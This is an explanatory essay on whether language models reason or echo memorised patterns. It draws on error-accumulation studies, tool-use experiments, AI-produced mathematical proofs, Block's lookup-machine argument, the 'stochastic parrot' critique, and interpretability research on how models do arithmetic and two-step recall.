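Real errors don't follow such a simple rule. With 12 disks, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50, but with 10 disks it sometimes got past move 100. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text until they tip the model into choosing a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which an error can push the model. With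 q = 2 it becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent at 30 moves, 63 per cent at 100, 14 per cent at 255 and 1 per cent at 1,000.

They tested this on eight tasks with two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and told the models exactly how to find each move. Accuracy still collapsed, along a curve close to the predicted one. Since the models were given the method, they must have failed in carrying it out.

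A good fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause, because many mechanisms could produce a curve of this shape. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula worked once the researchers told the model which method to use, so the model may have been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine such puzzles. It describes performance collapsing sharply on the Tower of Hanoi when the solution becomes too long to keep track of. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that Apple's results came from a quirk in how developers trained older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem. He offered no new test results, however, and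 said it would be interesting to revisit the old ones.

The best available test of later models uses a different task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reconstruct a random formula one term at a time. Each term counts only if three particular switches, out of 12, are all on. The formula's result depends on whether the number of terms that count is odd or even. At each step, the model gets the terms already found and 32 new examples, and has to cancel out the effect of the known terms to work out which three switches make up the next one. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

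| Terms already known | Sol, text only | Opus, text only | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

With 127 known terms, about half of which matter in any one example, the model has to check about 2,000 terms across the 32 examples. Both models failed almost completely without code and were nearly perfect with it. This result is much better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi program, because the formulas were random and the task was new, so the models are unlikely to have memorized a program for it.

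The models therefore had a method that worked, but couldn't carry it out reliably in text. In a further test, the researchers let two smaller models keep a program that had just solved one step but stopped them from running it on the next, so they had to do every calculation themselves. Both fell to about the level of guessing, even with the right procedure in front of them.

These failures don't look much like echoing. A model that fails after hundreds of small calculations may not have copied anything. The altered riddles are a better test of echoing because they need only one or two steps, so their length can't explain a wrong answer. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that users need models to apply a procedure reliably whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

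### Proofs that nobody had written

New mathematics can be used to test whether a model is reciting, even without access to its training data. If nobody had proved a theorem before, the training text can't contain a proof of it. But people have to be sure that no earlier proof exists.

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The executive deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that others had already published. The search was useful because some of the papers were hard to find, but GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions, not worked them out itself.

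In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions, which asks for the most pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart if we place n points on a flat surface. Four points, for example, can form five such pairs if we put them at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Many mathematicians had worked on this famous problem since 1946, so this time it's very unlikely that they had all overlooked a published solution.

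More famous problems were solved in the following months. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

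The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is especially hard to explain as echoing. According to this hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers had based many other results on it, so a model that echoed its training text would have treated it as probably true. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

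The models can't have recited the solutions to these problems, but they could have drawn on memorised techniques, as mathematicians do. Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, suggests that reasoning models combine familiar kinds of steps until the result passes a check. Even if this is right, the combination was new, and it solved a problem that people who knew the same techniques had failed to solve. This doesn't settle whether combining steps in this way differs in kind from pattern matching.

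A proof is also weak evidence of how reliable a model is. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts. If developers run it 300 times and can recognise a correct proof, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Someone who asks whether to drive to the carwash gets one answer and may not check it. The unit distance proof came in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine, but a list of solved problems leaves out those a model tried and failed to solve.

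Outsiders also can't easily see how the models found these proofs. Bubeck said that the unit distance model had reasoned as a human would, without proof-checking software, and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But the version OpenAI had released was a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help.

The proofs and the failed riddles come from different models under different conditions. Developers often used unreleased models for the mathematics and gave them a long time to think, while most of the models in the riddle study answered immediately. A more informative test would give several hundred altered riddles to a model that has proved a new theorem, once with thinking and once without. If it still answered "grandfather, father and son" after a long chain of thought, that would show that a model can do original mathematics and still echo.

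## Is reasoning different in kind from pattern matching?

Working out an answer differs in kind from looking up a stored one, but language models often do something in between. Researchers have found models that add numbers by combining many small rules, and models that compute real intermediate steps while also using a shortcut. Whether people call this reasoning depends partly on whether they judge a model by its answers or by how it produces them.

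### The machine with every conversation on file

In the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a machine could pass an hour-long test without thinking at all:

1. Programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible.
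2. The judge types a sentence, A.
3. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on like this.

Block's machine gives only sensible replies, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. His moves are brilliant, but they only echo someone else's intelligence. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post that defends tests like Turing's, calls Block's argument the best one against such tests.

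Block accepts that a machine could think without working like a person, just as Martians with very different minds could be intelligent. In his view, only certain processes, such as looking up replies, rule intelligence out.

The list would be impossibly long. Block estimates that there are roughly 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could go 10^1500 ways. He replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, since the argument is about what "intelligence" means. But this makes the argument less relevant to real models. Morris and colleagues estimated that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a trillion parameters hold only a few trillion bits. A model that can talk sensibly about almost anything must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

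However, a model could easily store a table of sums. Each of the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers takes about 11 bits, so the whole table takes about 9 million bits and would fit into 2.5 million parameters. Many models have thousands of times as many parameters.

Block also describes a smaller hybrid that combines some stored conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone mentioned their father, Weizenbaum's program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. The hybrid is closer than the full list to what critics suspect language models are.

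It would count against Block's view if people also turned out to think by looking up stored replies. Block concedes that it might then be right to call the machine intelligent, but he considers the psychological evidence overwhelmingly against people thinking this way, even if human thought is more mechanical than some people like to believe.

In practice, a difference in process usually shows up in behaviour if the tests are broad enough. Block's machine fails once a conversation runs longer than its programmers planned, and the learner with a table of two-digit sums fails on 347 + 238.

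### What "stochastic parrot" meant

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to claim that a language model stitches together sequences of words it has observed, according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. A model that works this way can produce sentences that nobody has written before, though people often use the phrase to mean that a model only repeats its training text.

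"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language pairs words with meanings, but training text contains only the words. The model therefore has no access to meaning, no intention to communicate, and no model of the world or of its reader. In this view, its text seems coherent because readers are used to finding meaning in words. The paper also cites studies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and similar systems, which did well on tests of understanding by using accidental clues in the questions. Their scores fell when researchers removed the clues.

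The new proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the stitching as haphazard. They don't directly refute the claim about meaning, since proof-checking software also handles proofs purely as strings of symbols. Clearer evidence against that claim would be an internal state that stands for something in the world and that the model uses to work out other facts about that thing.

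The premise about training also fits today's models less well. When developers reward a model for writing programs that run correctly, they give it information about whether its output works, which text alone doesn't provide. None of this gives a model an intention to communicate, so it doesn't affect that part of the claim.

### Results, reliability and the right reasons

Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher, told Quanta Magazine that talking about what models can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. This is reasonable for a computer-checked proof, which is correct however the model found it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is more sceptical about AI reasoning, makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes. She says nobody knows what statistical associations it uses, but they seem to work.

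If two models scored the same on every test people thought to run but behaved very differently on the next one, that would count against judging models by results alone. Something close to this happened in the riddle study, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same on the real riddles, but Opus did far worse on the altered ones.

Scores on altered riddles are results too, as someone who judges models by results could fairly point out. But the scores alone aren't enough to work out why Opus failed such easy questions or to guess which other easy questions it will get wrong. The best explanation is about process: the model remembered the original answers. Testers can follow it up by changing other famous questions.

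Bubeck's view is also partly about process. He says OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem by reasoning like a human, but a correct proof can't establish that it reasoned this way.

Linzen wants a model to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call that, and tests can show whether it does. Its accuracy shouldn't drop when a problem becomes longer or less familiar. By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol failed at reconstructing long formulas in text but passed when it could run code. The standard would be too strict as a definition of reasoning, since people who know long multiplication still make mistakes with 20-digit numbers. Reliability also isn't the only thing that matters, since mathematicians can use a proof even if the model rarely finds one.

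Mitchell wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust output they can't check. In Mitchell's own research, reasoning models did very well on visual analogy puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. The reasons would matter much less if shortcuts worked as well as the intended rules on new kinds of problem.

The maze experiments are a difficult case for Mitchell, because models trained on search records from the wrong mazes found more paths than models trained on the correct records. But the models trained on the wrong records may have found the paths by a sound method that the records they wrote didn't reflect.

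### Does "approximate retrieval" predict anything?

Kambhampati thinks reasoning models retrieve text that roughly fits the problem, and that this lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought adds words to the model's context that make a suitable continuation more likely. Kambhampati compares it to people mumbling to jog their memory, when the words themselves hardly matter as long as they help people remember something useful. This would explain why dots or irrelevant steps sometimes help.

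It would also explain why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming, where developers can automatically reward steps that lead to a correct result. Kambhampati calls the point beyond which a model can no longer follow the steps its "inference horizon", and expects more training to extend it.

Whether new proofs by language models refute the retrieval theory depends on what "retrieval" means. If it means finding something close to a stored text, a model's proof of a famous open problem refutes the theory. If it also includes combining familiar steps until the result passes a check, no proof could refute the theory, because mathematicians' proofs also consist largely of familiar steps, and the theory wouldn't distinguish models from people.

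The approximate retrieval theory can still make a useful prediction, which is that models do better on problems with familiar steps than on equally hard problems with unfamiliar ones. To test this, researchers could invent a number system, explain it to a model in writing, and set problems in it that match ordinary ones step for step. If the model did equally well on both, that would be strong evidence against the theory. In the chess experiment, models made far more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, as the theory predicts, but those positions may also have been harder.

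Kambhampati also suspects that models mostly don't learn the general algorithm for a task. The small transformer that ran programs far longer than any in its training clearly learned one, but its training was designed for this, so it isn't evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

### A spectrum with lookup at both ends

Nadgir and colleagues see pattern recognition and reasoning as two ends of a spectrum, and think the training data determines where a model falls on it. A model reasons step by step if each new token depends on only a little recent text, and recognises patterns if each new token depends on the whole context.

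To test this, they also trained versions of their equation-solving model that restated the current equation less often, down to once every seven operations. Models with longer intervals more often reached a correct answer after incorrect steps, and more often recovered from an earlier wrong equation.

We would expect this gradual change if pattern matching and reasoning lie on a spectrum. A sudden jump at one interval would have been evidence against a spectrum, and so would two models that learned from the same examples but ended up far apart. These experiments used only one model, so they could not test the second possibility.

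In reasoning, the steps have to depend on recent text, be valid, and lead to an answer. A phone keyboard that suggests a word based on the previous two meets the first requirement, but it doesn't reason.

In the researchers' theory, a model can solve new problems by looking up one stored step after another. Children do something similar when they add long numbers by recalling single-digit sums, even though they haven't memorized the total. This counts as reasoning under the working definition used here, so pattern matching can be part of reasoning rather than its opposite.

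### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four language models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, solve short arithmetic problems. The researchers looked for the circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that does the calculation. To see which parts mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and recorded how the answer changed.

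For "226 − 68 =", the circuit works roughly like this:

1. The first layer processes the two numbers and the minus sign where they stand in the text.
2. A few attention heads copy information about them to the position of the equals sign.
3. In the second half of the network, individual neurons respond to simple properties of the problem. One of them is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.
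4. Each active neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its property, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose two more neurons favour answers that end in 8 and answers between 140 and 165, and each neuron adds one point:

| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
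| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The neurons' combined output determines the answer, which no single neuron can do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rough rules.

The circuit explains nearly all of the model's success on these problems. The researchers tested it on problems the model could already solve, replacing the activity of everything else with its average. The circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. It needed about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of the later layers. The researchers could assign 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule.

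Disabling all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems the rule applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. This is good evidence that the model wasn't looking up answers in a stored table, because damage to a table would affect separate entries rather than a whole group of problems, such as those that start with an even number.

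But it doesn't look like a dependable algorithm either, because the rules sometimes fail to respond when they should, or support the right answer too weakly. On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. In Pythia, another of the four models, the rules developed gradually during training. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, unlike in the small networks that memorised first and found a rule much later.

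### Rough rules or a clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method in almost the same models. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them right. The models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles. Positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, like the hand of a clock, and the circles and line together form a kind of helix.

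In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the calculation takes four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the end of the problem.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. Later layers convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

For 47 + 38, the circle of 10 has 47 at position 7. Moving forward 8 steps passes the top and stops at 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, moving forward 38 steps from 47 gives 85. The circle of 100 would be enough by itself if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of 10. A little noise could turn 85 into 84 on the circle of 100, and the circle of 10 can correct that error.

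Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise suspect that models use circles because circles are more accurate than a line alone. They compare this to people, who add with decimal digits rather than slide rules. Digits are also a kind of helix, since they repeat every 10, 100 and so on.

When the researchers kept about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons and set the rest to their averages, the model still completed 80 per cent of the sums. Replacing the activity of those neurons with the values predicted by the helix formula worked about three quarters as well. The researchers couldn't find out exactly how the model combines the two helices in the third step, but they suspect it uses the trigonometric rule cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. The helix explained addition better than some other tasks, such as division and multiplication by 1.5.

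The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. One account treats a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 as a rough rule, while the other treats it as reading a position on the circle of 10. A neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 could similarly be reading the line or a larger circle. But the accounts differ on whether the parts form one coherent method, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes the question as open.

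Neither method is as general as carrying. Both studies used only numbers that are single tokens in these models, so the models didn't see separate digits. Models that split numbers into digits need some other way to combine the digits. A method that works only on a limited range of numbers can still be a procedure, but longer sums would require a different one.

### From Dallas to Austin

Two-step factual questions allow a more direct test because the intermediate answer has a name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without a written chain of thought. It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital.

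The researchers built a copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which each respond to a single recognisable idea. In this copy, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these features raised the score of "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that runs alongside these steps.

They then tested the steps in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it produced "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because a stored link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California. The result is also evidence against Bender and colleagues' claim that a language model has no model of the world, at least if a usable internal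 representation of Texas counts as a small part of one.

The same study found that the model sometimes plans ahead. In one rhyming couplet, features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so the model isn't stitching words together haphazardly here either.

Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for how much of the model's behaviour the Texas circuit explains. Their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small fraction of what happens. The examples show that real intermediate steps occur, but not how common they are.

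Other studies find less orderly steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that combine two to four facts. In three-step questions that GPT-J answered correctly, the answer became readable at the end of the question after about 5 layers on average, and the two linking items only after 10 or 11. If the model followed a simple chain, the linking items would appear first. But the model may not use an item as soon as researchers can read it, so this doesn't prove the model skipped the steps.

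The steps are clearer in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that each item the model retrieves helps it find the next one. Items further along the chain become readable after more passes, and accuracy on longer chains improves similarly. This looks much more like a general procedure than a collection of rough rules.

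Training data can determine whether a model can connect two facts it knows. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), transformers failed on new two-step combinations because they hadn't learned that an item in an answer is the same item when it appears in a question. Adding examples that map an item to itself, such as "b → b", taught them this. These examples contain no new facts, so a filter that looks for informative text would probably remove them.

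The Dallas circuit also suggests an explanation for the altered riddles. A shortcut does no harm when it leads to the same answer as the intermediate steps. Changing the question may make the two lead to different answers, and the model's answer then depends on which has more influence. Researchers could test this by tracing how the same model processes a riddle and its altered version, and then weakening the shortcut. If the model then solved the altered riddle, it was already able to reason about it before the shortcut was weakened.
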